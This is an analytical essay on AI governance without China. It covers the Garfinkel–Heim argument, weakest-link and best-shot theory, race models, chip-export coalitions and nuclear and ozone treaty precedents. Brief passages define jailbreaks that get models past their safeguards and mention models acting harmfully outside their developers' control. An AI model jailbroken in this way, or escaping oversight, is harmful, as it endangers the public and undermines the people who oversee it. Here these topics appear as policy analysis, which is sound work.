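# Global AI governance without China, and the danger unsafe Chinese frontier models could pose to other states

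## The argument made in 2023 and what it claims

Global AI governance means the agreements, standards and institutions through which states try to manage the risks of artificial intelligence together. China is one of the few countries with companies that can build the most capable AI systems. Since governments took up the subject in earnest in 2023, researchers and politicians have disagreed about whether global governance can work without China, and about how much danger carelessly built Chinese systems would pose to everyone else.

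In July 2023, Ben Garfinkel and Lennart Heim argued in *What Should the Global Summit on AI Safety Try to Accomplish?* that global AI governance "will likely fail if it does not ultimately include China". They wrote that China's failure to adopt responsible safety policies could threaten the security of all other states, and that outside constraints, such as export controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, "will probably only delay China's ability to create high-risk models". Both worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation that grew out of Oxford University and that Garfinkel directed. GovAI had gathered a small group of experts to discuss what the first global summit on AI safety should aim for. The British government had announced in June that it would host the summit, which took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November.

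Put in order, the argument runs:

1. An unsafe AI model built in one country can harm people in all the others.
2. China can build such models, or will be able to.
3. Outside constraints can delay this but probably cannot prevent it.
4. So global governance that leaves China out will probably fail.

The word "ultimately" limits the conclusion to where governance has to end up, so someone could accept it and still think China should not have been at the first summit. Garfinkel and Heim gave separate reasons for inviting China early.

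The first three steps establish that Chinese models could one day endanger other countries if their makers are careless. The conclusion also depends on two claims, or something close to them, that these steps don't establish. The first is that China would be careless if left to itself. This can't be assumed, because a government that fears losing control of a model, or fears terrorists using one, has its own reasons to regulate. The second is that bringing China in would make it more careful, and much of the dispute in 2023 was about this claim.

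The passage does not represent the settled view of a field. Garfinkel and Heim's post drew on a workshop held under the Chatham House rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not who said it. They said plainly that the post was not a consensus statement, and at least one attendee opposed inviting China at all. They also did not argue for the three sentences at any length.

Garfinkel and Heim's description of China as "the world's third major AI power" is now dated. They didn't name the other two powers, though one must be the United States. Rankings now usually put China second, because it leads the world in research papers and patents while the United States still makes more of the top models, according to Stanford HAI's *2026 AI Index Report* (2026). NDTV's *India Ranks 3rd In AI Competitiveness After US And China* reported that Stanford's 2025 scoring of national AI strength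 gave the United States 78.6 points and China 36.95, with India third. If anything, China's higher ranking helps the argument, whose second premise needs China to be capable.

### The terms

A *frontier model* is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability that exists at the time, so a model that counted as frontier in 2023 would not today. The governments at Bletchley used nearly the same definition in their joint declaration, which *On the UK Summit* reproduces, and said they were most worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology.

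Garfinkel and Heim did not define *high-risk model*, but the phrase most sensibly means a model that could seriously help with cyberattacks or with biological or chemical weapons, or could act harmfully outside its developer's control. Supporters of regulation writing in Lawfare had similar abilities in mind, plus producing persuasive disinformation. They thought the next generation of models was likely enough to have such abilities to justify rules aimed at those models.

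The argument depends on distinguishing frontier models from high-risk ones. Whether a model is frontier depends on how it compares with other models, while high-risk is an absolute standard. A frontier model may be harmless if nobody has yet built a dangerous one. Once somebody has, a country that always trails the leader can still build a high-risk model later. The *capability lag* is the time a country's models take to reach a level of capability after a leading model first reaches it. A one-year lag delays the danger by a year, which is useful if other states act in that time.

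Developers add *safeguards* to their models, which are training and filters meant to make a model refuse harmful requests. A *jailbreak* is a prompt that gets the model to answer anyway. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can repair a weakness or cut off a user. It can do neither with an *open-weight model*, because anyone can download, run and modify the trained parameters (the numbers set by training), and the developer cannot recall them. *Why China's Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant* (Henshall and Gordon, 2023) reported that Wu Zhaohui, China's vice-minister of science and technology, defended the open release of models in his speech at Bletchley.

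*Compute* is the processing power, supplied by specialised chips, that developers use to train and run AI models. *Chipmaking equipment* is the machinery that makes those chips, especially the lithography machines that print their circuits. *Export controls* are government rules that ban the export of named goods or require a licence for it. The United States has applied them to advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment bound for China since 2022. These controls restrict hardware, so they don't block other ways of building capable models, such as *distillation*, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one to gain some of its ability at lower cost.

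An *AI safety institute* is a state-backed body that studies or tests advanced models. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced the British one in the week before the summit, to monitor AI development and share its findings worldwide, according to Chatham House's *The UK AI summit can succeed by generating momentum for effective governance* (2023). The British institute is now called the AI Security Institute, and its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

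### What counts as including China, and as failing

People who say that governance must "include" China can mean at least three things. The weakest is that Chinese officials attend the talks, speak and perhaps sign a declaration. The second is that China requires of its own developers roughly what other states require of theirs, with or without a signed agreement. The third is that China joins a binding agreement and others can check whether it complies. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023), which Heim co-wrote a month after the post, sets out a scheme of roughly this third kind, in which an international body would certify whether jurisdictions comply with international standards.

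A state can attend every summit and change nothing at home, or regulate its developers strictly without attending any. Garfinkel and Heim feared a China that "does not adopt responsible AI safety policies". Parallel rules in China would address that fear if China enforced them and other states could tell that it did. The invitation debated in 2023 offered China a seat at a summit, which would address the fear only if it led to such rules.

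"Fail" is also ambiguous. It can mean that states never reach an agreement, or that they reach one and the harm happens anyway, because the dangerous model came from a country the agreement did not bind or from a member that ignored it.

The 2023 claim looks doubtful on the first meaning, because a group of like-minded states can agree without China, and probably more easily. It is more convincing on the second, because even if every other state fully observed an agreement, one capable country would still be free to build and release what it likes. Including China would make an agreement more likely to prevent harm, but it may also make an agreement harder to reach or leave it with fewer commitments.

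Garfinkel and Heim recognised that inviting China could make an agreement harder to reach. Nearly all the drawbacks they listed concern that difficulty: other states and organisations might lose enthusiasm, disagreement would grow, and participants might not discuss some topics freely in front of Chinese representatives. They thought side meetings among smaller groups would ease this but not remove it.

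### Why invite China early

Workshop participants gave three main reasons for inviting China early. The first was a lack of other venues. The OECD, the G7 and any meeting the United States called would exclude China by default, while the United Nations, which includes China, might struggle to get anything done. Some participants thought the summit could be the only chance.

Timing was another reason to include China from the start. Chinese policy on advanced AI was still unsettled in mid-2023, and Garfinkel and Heim expected it to lose this "plasticity" quickly as Beijing wrote its own regulations and issued its own statements. They also thought states were more willing to accept rules they had helped to write, so China would be more likely to adopt a framework if it could see itself as a co-creator than if it joined at the second or third meeting, after the text was finished.

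As evidence that China might respond, they pointed to the prominent Chinese academics who had signed a public statement on AI risk from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. Fynn Heide, a GovAI scholar who studied Chinese AI policy, told the workshop that the summit could influence China for the better. This evidence is fairly weak, because the signatures show that some academics in China are concerned but not how much weight the government gives to that concern.

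In *Without China onside, Sunak's global AI safety summit will be pointless*, an opinion piece published the week before the summit, Petropoulos argued that people can copy a dangerous model between devices cheaply and misuse it from anywhere, so everyone's safety depends on the least cautious developer. He also expected chip controls to become less effective, because a black market for high-end chips was growing, Washington had already needed a second round of rules to close loopholes, and developers were using their chips about 2.5 times more efficiently each year. At that rate, a model that needs 1,000 chips today would need 400 after one year, 160 after two and 64 after three.

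Petropoulos also thought that China might catch up with Western progress or overtake it, but that calculation doesn't show that the gap closes, because greater efficiency also helps whoever has the most chips. GovAI argued in early 2024 that falling costs let more groups reproduce existing capabilities but also help the biggest investors in compute keep their lead. The calculation does support the third premise as Garfinkel and Heim worded it, since China eventually reaches any fixed level of danger.

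### Why not

The British government at first suggested that only "like-minded" governments would attend. When it changed course, Liz Truss, Sunak's predecessor, wrote to him asking him to reconsider and to work with allies. Existing British policy gave her case some support. The government's own foreign-policy review had called China an "epoch-defining and systemic challenge", as Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023) noted, and Britain had barred the Chinese company Huawei from building its 5G network. Sunak answered that no strategy for AI could be serious without at least trying to engage all the leading AI powers.

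Before the summit, Air Street Press, a venture capital firm's publication, made the fullest case against the invitation and criticized the GovAI workshop by name. It first argued that China's domestic rules served political control more than safety. It quoted Matt Sheehan, a China specialist at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, who held that Beijing's overriding goal was to make the technology serve the Communist Party's agenda, particularly information control. It also argued that China habitually hid bad news, citing the four-month cover-up of the SARS outbreak in 2002.

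If all of that is right, Garfinkel and Heim's worry is more serious, because other countries have reason to fear the AI models of a government that hides its accidents. But there would be less reason to hope that inviting that government to a summit would change its behaviour.

Air Street next challenged that hope by criticising China's conduct in international bodies. It accused China of breaking promises to open its markets, made when it joined the World Trade Organisation in 2001. In the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency where states negotiate telecoms standards, China had backed a redesign of the internet that would give network operators far more control. Air Street also alleged that company delegates had to take their phones into the voting booth to prove that they had voted as instructed. But it conceded that democracies had blocked many of these efforts, which suggests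 that they can work in the same bodies as China without being defeated. That would be harder at a summit than in a body that votes, because each participant can try to weaken a text that everyone must sign.

Air Street also argued that democracies should agree on their aims before admitting "a motivated adversary", because they had not yet settled whether they wanted to prevent catastrophes, set standards for fair use or widen access to AI. If Garfinkel and Heim were right that China rejects frameworks it had no hand in creating, agreeing first risks China rejecting the result. Air Street didn't say what it would do if China stayed out for good.

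Jonathan Berry, the British minister for AI, replied to this line of criticism in the week of the summit. He told City A.M. (*UK minister*) that the world could not have one Chinese method of ensuring safety and another for everybody else, because "That would not be safe." Britain would discuss safety with China, he said, but share advances in the technology only with allies. A common method would require at least matching rules, which the invitation could not deliver because it only offered China a place at the summit.

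China did attend and signed the declaration, but Bill Drexel of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, doubted that much would follow. He said American diplomats try to separate out problems that both countries share, such as climate change, space debris and biological risks, but perceive that China "chronically subordinates" these to its wider contest with the United States. Robert Trager of Oxford University, who also led GovAI's work on international governance, told Henshall and Gordon that rivals can cooperate on a narrow interest without mending their relations, as Washington and Moscow did over the spread of nuclear weapons in 1968.

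Drexel also suggested that if China's leaders came to believe export controls had made it impossible to keep pace with America, they might themselves push for strict international safety measures to slow the Americans down. Garfinkel and Heim had treated the controls as a way to gain time. On Drexel's account, the controls could also give Beijing a motive to negotiate, but only as long as its leaders believed they were working.

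## What theory says about rules that leave out a major power

Whether one absent country can undo what the others do depends on how their efforts combine. Economists have worked this out for *public goods*, which benefit everyone once they exist and which one person can use without leaving less for others. A stable climate is one example, and *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel et al., 2025) suggests that protection from dangerous AI may be another. If so, states will tend to spend too little on it, because each benefits from what the others spend even if it spends nothing itself.

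### How efforts combine

Economists traditionally assumed that the amount of a public good is the sum of what everyone contributes. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, added two other rules. Under the *weakest-link* rule the smallest contribution sets the level for everyone, as when each person looks after one link of a chain. Under the *best-shot* rule only the largest contribution counts.

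In *Why Cooperate?* (2007), the economist Scott Barrett sorted global problems in much the same way. One country can supply some goods by itself, such as a missile system that could divert an asteroid, an example from Anomaly's (2009) review of the book. Other goods depend on whichever state does least. The world can't eradicate polio, for example, while one country still has it. A third group falls in between and depends on combined effort, such as limiting climate change. Monaco can stay out of a climate treaty without doing any harm, but a very large emitter can't.

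Hirshleifer found that people fall short by less under the weakest-link rule than under the ordinary sum, and by more under best-shot. In a weakest-link problem, a country whose effort is already the smallest lowers its own protection if it does less, so it gains little by leaving the work to others. When only the best effort counts, as in best-shot, everyone can wait for somebody else to make it. Harrison and Hirshleifer, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested this with groups whose members contributed in sequence, and the results strongly supported the theory.

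There is some reason for optimism about China, because if a careless Chinese model would hurt China too, Beijing has its own reason to match the care that others take. This assumes that carelessness brings no reward, but a company that skips its safety tests can release its model sooner. By the same logic, if Americans expect China to be careless, their own extra care starts to look wasted.

"AI safety" covers several problems, and they don't all follow the same rule.

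If every developer runs some chance of losing control of a model, the world's chance of an accident is roughly the sum of theirs, so any developer that takes more care lowers it. On this view, the world can ignore countries that train no powerful models, but it can't ignore China, one of the two largest producers. Blomquist and colleagues instead apply the weakest-link rule to unsafe development, because harm from one place can spread everywhere, as a disease does. The weakest-link rule explains why China matters to other countries, but it understates what they can do alone, since careful American developers would still remove the American share of the risk.

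Misuse is much closer to a true weakest-link problem. Someone who wants help with a cyberattack will use whichever capable model refuses least, so strict safeguards on nine models achieve little if a tenth is equally capable and has none. Safeguards on the leading models do protect people until a less guarded model catches up. After that, a country outside the rules can cancel most of the benefit, especially if its developers release open-weight models.

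Defence is largely a best-shot problem, because one laboratory can find a software flaw or design a vaccine and then give the answer to everybody. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) proposes a joint safety research project of this kind, probably led by risk-conscious governments such as the American and British, which would publish its safety findings for international use. China wouldn't have to join for this to work. But other countries would still have to install the patch or distribute the vaccine. Some safety research also makes models more capable, so a government may not want to share it with a rival. Blomquist and colleagues call this the "safety-capability paradox".

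So the theoretical case for including China is strongest for misuse, weaker for accidents and weakest for defence.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose two blocs build powerful AI, and each has a 2% chance per year of causing a worldwide catastrophe. All numbers in this example are invented. Each bloc has a 98% chance of getting through a year safely, so the chance that both get through ten years is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. That leaves a 33% chance of catastrophe.

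| What the blocs do | Calculation | Chance of catastrophe within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Neither takes more care | 1 − 0.98²⁰ | 33% |
| One cuts its yearly chance to 0.2% | 1 − 0.998¹⁰ × 0.98¹⁰ | 20% |
| One cuts its chance, and the other reaches the dangerous level three years late | 1 − 0.998¹⁰ × 0.98⁷ | 15% |
| Both cut their chance to 0.2% | 1 − 0.998²⁰ | 4% |

Acting alone, the careful bloc takes 13 percentage points off the total risk, a large reduction even without the other side's cooperation. Delaying the careless bloc takes off another 5. Persuading it to be equally careful, without any delay, would take off 16. Even if the careful bloc stopped building AI altogether, the careless one would still run an 18% risk over the ten years.

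Whether this counts as governance that "will likely fail", in Garfinkel and Heim's words, depends on the yearly risk and how long it lasts. At 2% a year, the careless bloc would probably get through the decade without a catastrophe. For a catastrophe to become more likely than not, the risk would have to be nearly 7% a year for ten years, or stay at 2% for about 34 years. Over thirty years, the total risk is 49% if one bloc acts alone, 45% if it also gets the three-year delay, and 11% if both are careful. The longer the period, the less the delay helps compared with cooperation, which fits Garfinkel and Heim's claim that governance must "ultimately" include China.

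The table depends on three assumptions, and changing any of them can change the conclusion.

The first assumption is that the two blocs' risks are independent. Suppose instead that their models share the same hidden flaws, perhaps because one bloc copied the other's methods, so that whenever the careful bloc's models fail, the careless bloc's do too. The starting risk is then only 18%, since both would fail together. But extra care by one bloc no longer lowers the total risk, while extra care by both lowers it to 2%. Accidents are then a weakest-link problem, in which the total risk depends on the less careful bloc.

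The second assumption is that neither bloc changes its behaviour in response to the other. If the careless bloc sees its rival slow down and rushes to overtake it, its yearly chance might rise from 2% to 3.8%, returning the total to 33%. Misuse could have the same effect without a race, if people refused by one bloc's models switch to the other's. A delay can also backfire if the late bloc hurries to catch up. If its chance is then 3% a year for its remaining seven years, the total is 21%, slightly worse than with no delay.

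Finally, the table doesn't account for any preparation during the three years. If the careful bloc builds defences that stop half of the catastrophes the other bloc would have caused, the total falls from 15% to 9%. Defences that stop nine in ten would bring it down to 3%, which is lower than if both blocs were careful. Somebody who expects defences that good can reasonably think that China's participation isn't essential. The actual length of the delay depends on the supply of chips.

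### What a race does to safety

Theorists have studied the second assumption most. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first transformative AI. Each team is randomly assigned a capability *c* between 0 and a maximum μ, then chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first, so taking more precautions slows a team down. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

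A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between the two teams. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest case, no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ, and winning rather than losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of teams, and in that case the cut only makes a disaster slightly more likely. The two effects balance at *s* = μ/(*en*), so all the teams settle on that safety level, up to a maximum of 1. Safety falls with more enmity or more teams, and rises with μ because skill then decides the race and cutting safety gains little.

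Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ = 1, so that dropping every precaution can make up for the widest possible gap in skill, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
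| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Enmity matters a great deal, particularly between two teams. Adding teams increases the danger in every row of this table, but it can reduce the danger when skill matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own strength. In that case, only weak teams gamble, and a weak team is less likely to win against a larger field.

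Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that ignorance is always safest in their model, because a team that knows it is behind, or that a rival is close, has a reason to take risks. This is weaker evidence against agreements that let rivals inspect each other than it seems, because real developers already know something about their own strength. The relevant comparison is therefore often between the last two columns, where openness doesn't change the risk between bitter rivals and lowers it between moderate ones. At higher values of μ, openness can make bitter rivals more dangerous.

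When every team has full information, the leader's safety equals its lead over the second team divided by the enmity between them. A country can therefore make itself safer by pulling further ahead or by becoming less hostile to its rival. Chip controls might widen the lead but increase the enmity, and a policy that doubled both would leave safety unchanged.

I would be a mistake to read forecasts into these percentages.

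The model ends after one race for one prize, but real developers keep releasing new systems, and the loser can still build something dangerous later. It also leaves out any agreement that the teams could enforce on each other. That omission matters because *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), a survey of research on AI safety and ethics, found that papers on races disagree mainly about whether developers and states can make cooperation credible and enforceable. The papers largely agree that competition undermines precautions.

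Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust and merging teams where possible. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) gives another reason to include a second group in decisions. Each group might accept some risk to the public to pursue its own goals, but both care about public safety, so joint control should rule out gambles that only one of them likes. The benefit depends on what the second group can veto. Including China would make the world safer if China could stop a dangerous training run, but might make things worse if it could block a safety rule. ARCHES warns that adding groups doesn't automatically help.

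### Dropping safeguards in order to win

Politicians often conclude instead that their own country should drop its safeguards and win the race. Gilad Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice" in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). Abiri argues that the policy makes sense only if three things are true: a burst of speed produces a lasting lead, safety rules slow developers down enough to matter, and arriving first adds more security than rushed deployment removes.

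Abiri has the most evidence against the idea of a lasting lead. On Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare models' answers, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025, even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing infrastructure. He attributes the narrowing to falling costs, open-weight releases, leaks and researchers who change jobs. The figures are now old, and users' preferences among chatbots are weak evidence of which model is better at finding software flaws. But the figures do count against the idea that more resources guarantee a long lead.

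Abiri argues that well-designed regulation often helps innovation by reducing uncertainty. Much of the research behind this concerns environmental rules, so it is weaker evidence about AI, where a few months can matter more. He also argues that deregulation makes cyberattacks and disinformation easier in the near term, later spreads the ability to make biological weapons, and eventually encourages states to deploy systems they can't control.

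In the worked example, a bloc that drops its own safeguards because the other has none raises the total from 20% back to 33%. It would have to gain a lot from winning to justify that. Abiri's argument therefore supports keeping safeguards at home whether or not China does the same. But it is also a problem for people who want to govern AI without China, since they too need a lasting lead.

### Managing without China

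Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, sets out the most developed plan for a coalition of allies in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024). He proposes an international agency that would set safety standards for frontier AI and monitor whether states enforce them. To back the agency, members of a *Secure Chips Agreement* would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any state the agency had not found compliant. He models this on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which restricts exports of nuclear material to states that don't accept international safeguards.

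An agreement to control the supply of AI chips is attractive because few countries have to join it. Belfield places the essential suppliers in the United States and in Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, which are all American allies or partners. Many steps in making AI chips involve only one to three companies, whereas each of the dual-use goods that nuclear suppliers control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. The chips also go out of date quickly, so a state can't stockpile enough to ignore the agreement for long. The most advanced AI chips are only about 1 in 400,000 of all chips, so ordinary trade could continue.

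Belfield would begin with a registry that gives each advanced chip a unique identity and tracks its owner, using reports from as few as six companies. Audits and security features built into the chips would follow, and members would tie exports to compliance with the agency's standards only after that. The supplying states would have a reason to take part, because none would want to regulate its own developers and then sell chips to a "compute haven" that undercuts those developers.

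Belfield thinks China would probably stay outside the agency at first, because of the general hostility between Beijing and Washington, Chinese anger over the existing chip controls and American fears of espionage. The plan would therefore start without China and use chips to induce it to join later, since a state that complied with the agreement could buy them again. He argues that this would treat China better than the current controls, which give it no way to regain access.

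Belfield acknowledges that the scheme would encourage smuggling, more efficient methods and domestic chipmaking, and that importers such as the United Arab Emirates might resent it. Its weakest premise is that dangerous AI will keep needing enormous amounts of compute, and he says his proposals would be much less compelling if that changed. Even if the latest models always need a huge data centre, the efficiency gains that Petropoulos described make a model of a given ability cheaper to build every year. The coalition would then have to control more and more ordinary chips, or accept that countries outside it can build the kind of model that was dangerous a few years earlier.

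That is less of a problem if the coalition has used those years well. A leading country could use part of its lead to test its models before release, and the rest to build defences against what others will develop later. Blomquist and colleagues note that great powers may act as a "privileged group", which means they gain enough from a public good to provide it whatever others do. The United States would benefit so much from better cybersecurity or faster vaccines that it might develop them for its own sake. The race model also supports this strategy, because a leader with a wide margin can take more precautions.

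This argument fails if the leader doesn't slow down. No single developer in the United States can decide to use the national lead for safety, because several companies are competing with each other. A company that is two weeks ahead of an American rival risks being overtaken if it slows down, even if it is a year ahead of China. Belfield proposes bringing the largest training runs into a joint project between the United States and its allies, which would reduce the number of teams in the race model. Without such a project, or a law that binds all the companies at once, the lead may disappear before anyone uses it for safety.

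Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang rely on threats instead in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They describe *mutual assured AI malfunction*, in which any state that makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The rivals might begin with spying and covert interference in training runs, and could go as far as bombing data centres. The prospect of sabotage should deter every major power from trying. The three think this threat already exists, and want states to make it more stable by clarifying how they would escalate and by building large data centres away from cities.

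A threat of sabotage needs no treaty and no trust, which is an advantage if China won't sign anything. But China must understand the threat and believe that restraint will spare it from attack, so the approach still depends on a kind of tacit bargain with China. It is also hard to know when to strike. AI improves gradually, so there is no clear signal like a nuclear launch, and a rival may not be able to tell an ordinary training run from one that would give the other side a decisive advantage. If the rival waits too long, the threat is useless, and if it acts too early, it may start a war over an ordinary model. Sabotage may also gain only a few months if the other side has copies of its work elsewhere.

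Even if states solved that problem, deterrence would cover only part of the danger Garfinkel and Heim had in mind. A Chinese company that releases an open-weight model with poor safeguards isn't making a bid for dominance. Other states are unlikely to bomb its data centre over the release, and doing so would be pointless once people had downloaded the model. Hendrycks and his co-authors propose a different policy for terrorists and other rogue groups, in which states keep dangerous chips and model weights away from them. For models built in China, that would depend on the Chinese government.

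## What earlier treaties and technology embargoes show

Other states have had to rely on Chinese restraint before. In the 1960s China built nuclear weapons while the existing nuclear powers made rules without it. Governments have also paid reluctant countries to join a treaty, trusted a member that turned out to be cheating, and refused to sell technology to rivals. These cases test some of the assumptions behind the 2023 argument, though none is a close match for AI.

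### Nuclear tests without China

By the early 1960s, nuclear tests in the open air had spread radioactive fallout around the world. In July 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. Their Partial Test Ban Treaty took effect that October. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* reproduces a prediction that there would be an effort to sign up as many countries as possible, to isolate China as the only one refusing.

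China refused to join the Limited Test Ban Treaty. On the day of its first nuclear test, 16 October 1964, the Chinese government repeated its charge that the treaty was "a big fraud to fool the people of the world" and accused the three powers behind it of protecting their monopoly (*The Atomic Bomb*, 1964). The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Chinese Government Statement on the Complete Prohibition and Total Destruction* says that China had proposed, as an alternative, a meeting of heads of government to discuss destroying all nuclear weapons. In June 1966 Beijing still said it would not join under any circumstance, the N.Z. Press Association's *Limited Test Ban* reported.

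China's rejection of the 1963 test ban fits Garfinkel and Heim's view that states resist rules they had no hand in writing. But *Between Aid and Restriction* (Shen and Xia, 2012) reports that Moscow asked China in 1958 to support a ban on making and testing nuclear weapons, and that China did not reply. By 1963 China was also about a year from needing to test its own bomb, so it would probably have rejected a test ban whoever had drafted it.

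China went on testing in the atmosphere until 1980. France, which also stayed out of the treaty, had stopped in 1974, according to the United Nations. The treaty still achieved most of what its members wanted. Its three original members, which had carried out 455 of the 528 atmospheric tests in the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally*, stopped testing there. Makhijani and Ruff (2022), in *Summary of Health and Environmental Impacts of Nuclear Testing*, put the combined force of China's 23 atmospheric tests at 20.7 megatons, of which 12.7 came from nuclear fission, the main source of fallout. The UN's scientific committee on radiation, in *Exposures to the public from man-made sources of radiation*, gives 189 megatons of fission for all countries, so China's share of the fission total was about 7%.

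The treaty did much less to limit the weapons themselves. Its members moved their testing underground, and the United States carried out 47 tests in 1963 and 45 in 1964. The treaty also didn't keep China from getting the bomb, but it banned only certain tests, and China hadn't signed it.

Total fallout is the sum of each country's emissions, so three large polluters could fix most of the problem by themselves. This precedent is encouraging for AI accidents to the extent that their risks also add up across countries, but not for misuse, because one unguarded model can undo much of the benefit of safeguards on other models.

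### Joining late

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 was meant to stop more states from getting nuclear weapons. In the 1970s China called it a conspiracy by the two superpowers, according to *27 years on, China is still committed to the NPT treaty* (2019) from the state broadcaster CGTN. China joined on 9 March 1992, as the 144th member. France followed that August, according to the US Department of State's *Accession by France to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* (1992).

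By then, China had to give up fairly little to join. The treaty lets states that had tested a weapon before 1967 keep their arsenals, and China had done so more than two years before that cutoff. It did give up the freedom to help other states develop weapons. That mattered because American officials had concluded in the early 1980s that China was helping Pakistan to develop a bomb, and investigators later found what they believed was a Chinese warhead design in Libya.

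I think the Libyan discovery is the closest nuclear parallel to an open-weight model, because a design that leaves its owner can reach countries the owner never dealt with. But whoever had the drawings still needed uranium or plutonium and an industry to produce it, whereas someone who downloads a model needs only enough chips to run it.

China has since joined most of the remaining arrangements. According to its Ministry of Foreign Affairs, it joined the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1984 and the Zangger Committee, whose members agree on which nuclear exports need safeguards, in 1997. China signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty on 24 September 1996, the day it opened for signature and eight weeks after China's last announced nuclear test. According to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor, China has never ratified the treaty.

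Beijing's hostility to limits on nuclear weapons in 1963 was a poor guide to its position thirty years later, which is a reason to doubt that China will never accept outside rules on AI. But China accepted nuclear limits after it had built and tested the weapons. If it delayed similarly with AI, it would join once it had the models that worried everyone else. Its joining could still help to stop those models from spreading further, but would not stop China from building them.

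Membership hasn't ended the suspicion either. According to CAPSS (2026), the American official Thomas DiNanno claimed that China had secretly conducted a nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and muffled it by "decoupling", which weakens the seismic waves that monitoring stations pick up. China denied it. The CTBTO, which monitors the 1996 ban, dates the last declared or detected test to September 2017, in North Korea (*The longest nuclear test-free period since 1945*, 2026). That record can't settle the matter, because a successfully hidden test would be neither declared nor detected.

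### Paying a country to join, then checking

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the best case for including China. The treaty set out to phase down CFCs, ozone-damaging chemicals used in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. China stayed out at first. It planned to make many refrigerators, and it objected that rich countries had caused the damage and that the substitutes cost more.

The members used both a threat and an offer. They restricted trade in CFCs, and later in products containing CFCs, with countries outside the treaty. Each new member strengthened the threat by leaving outsiders with fewer countries to trade with. The restrictions also discouraged companies from moving production to countries without rules on CFCs.

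In London in 1990, the members of the Montreal Protocol set up a Multilateral Fund to pay developing countries' extra costs of switching away from ozone-depleting chemicals. They planned an initial budget of $160 million over three years and agreed to raise it to $240 million if China and India joined the treaty. Developing countries also got ten more years to comply. China joined in 1991.

The threat and the offer came almost together, so it is hard to say which did more. The bargain was also unusually easy, because substitutes for CFCs were becoming available and a country that switched to them still had working refrigerators. An AI treaty might ask China to hold back models that it thinks it needs for its economy and its army, and no plausible fund would compensate it for that loss. The trade rule carries over best, and Belfield's plan for chips resembles it because a country can end the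 restriction by complying.

Membership in the Montreal Protocol did not guarantee compliance. The treaty required developing countries to end CFC production by 2010, but worldwide emissions of CFC-11, one of these chemicals, rose unexpectedly from 2013. Scientists reported the increase in 2018.

A year later, *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby, Park and colleagues, 2019) traced much of the global rise to eastern China. It combined frequent air measurements from Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan with computer models of how winds carry gases, to find which emissions would best explain the concentrations at the two stations. Eastern China had emitted about 7,000 tonnes a year more in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, plus or minus 3,000 tonnes. This increase made up at least 40 to 60% of the global rise, and most of it came from around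 the provinces of Shandong and Hebei.

The measurements couldn't show which industry was responsible. According to the University of Bristol's *Scientists discover the source of new CFC emissions*, earlier investigations by campaigners and journalists had pointed to Chinese foam manufacturers, and the authorities had closed some illegal factories. By 2019, emissions from eastern China had fallen to about 5,000 tonnes a year, below the 2008–2012 level of roughly 7,200. Later measurements from the same stations suggest that the world avoided any substantial delay in the ozone layer's recovery, though foam and other products in the region may still hold up to 112,000 extra tonnes of the gas.

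This is a good precedent in that the culprits were apparently companies breaking Chinese law, and once foreign scientists had produced evidence, Beijing had both a treaty obligation to meet and a domestic law to enforce. If a Chinese AI company ignored safety rules, other governments would want to be able to produce similar evidence, and they would want Beijing to have a similar treaty obligation and domestic law.

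Other states would have trouble getting evidence of a careless AI training run in China because it releases nothing they can sample. CFC-11, by contrast, drifts across borders whether or not the polluter cooperates, so two stations outside China were enough to gather evidence of the emissions. Even then, the search took years, and The Conversation (2019) noted gaps in the networks that trace emissions to a region.

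### A member that cheated

The Soviet Union helped negotiate the Biological Weapons Convention, signed it in 1972 and was one of the three states that kept the official treaty documents. The convention, which took effect in 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but has no inspection system. A state that suspects another of a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

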